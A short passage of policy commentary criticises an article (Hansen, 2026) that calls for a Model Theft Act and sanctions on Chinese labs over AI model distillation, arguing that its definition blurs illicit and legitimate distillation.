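In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the government to pass the Model Theft Act, which was still not law, and to impose trade sanctions on Chinese labs implicated in distillation. Hansen argues that these measures would give the US more time to develop its models safely. But the article defines distillation as something a company does "using false accounts", which describes only the illicit kind. A law that also failed to distinguish illicit distillation from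 other kinds could cover a company that distils its own models, or a university that trains a small model on a chatbot's answers.
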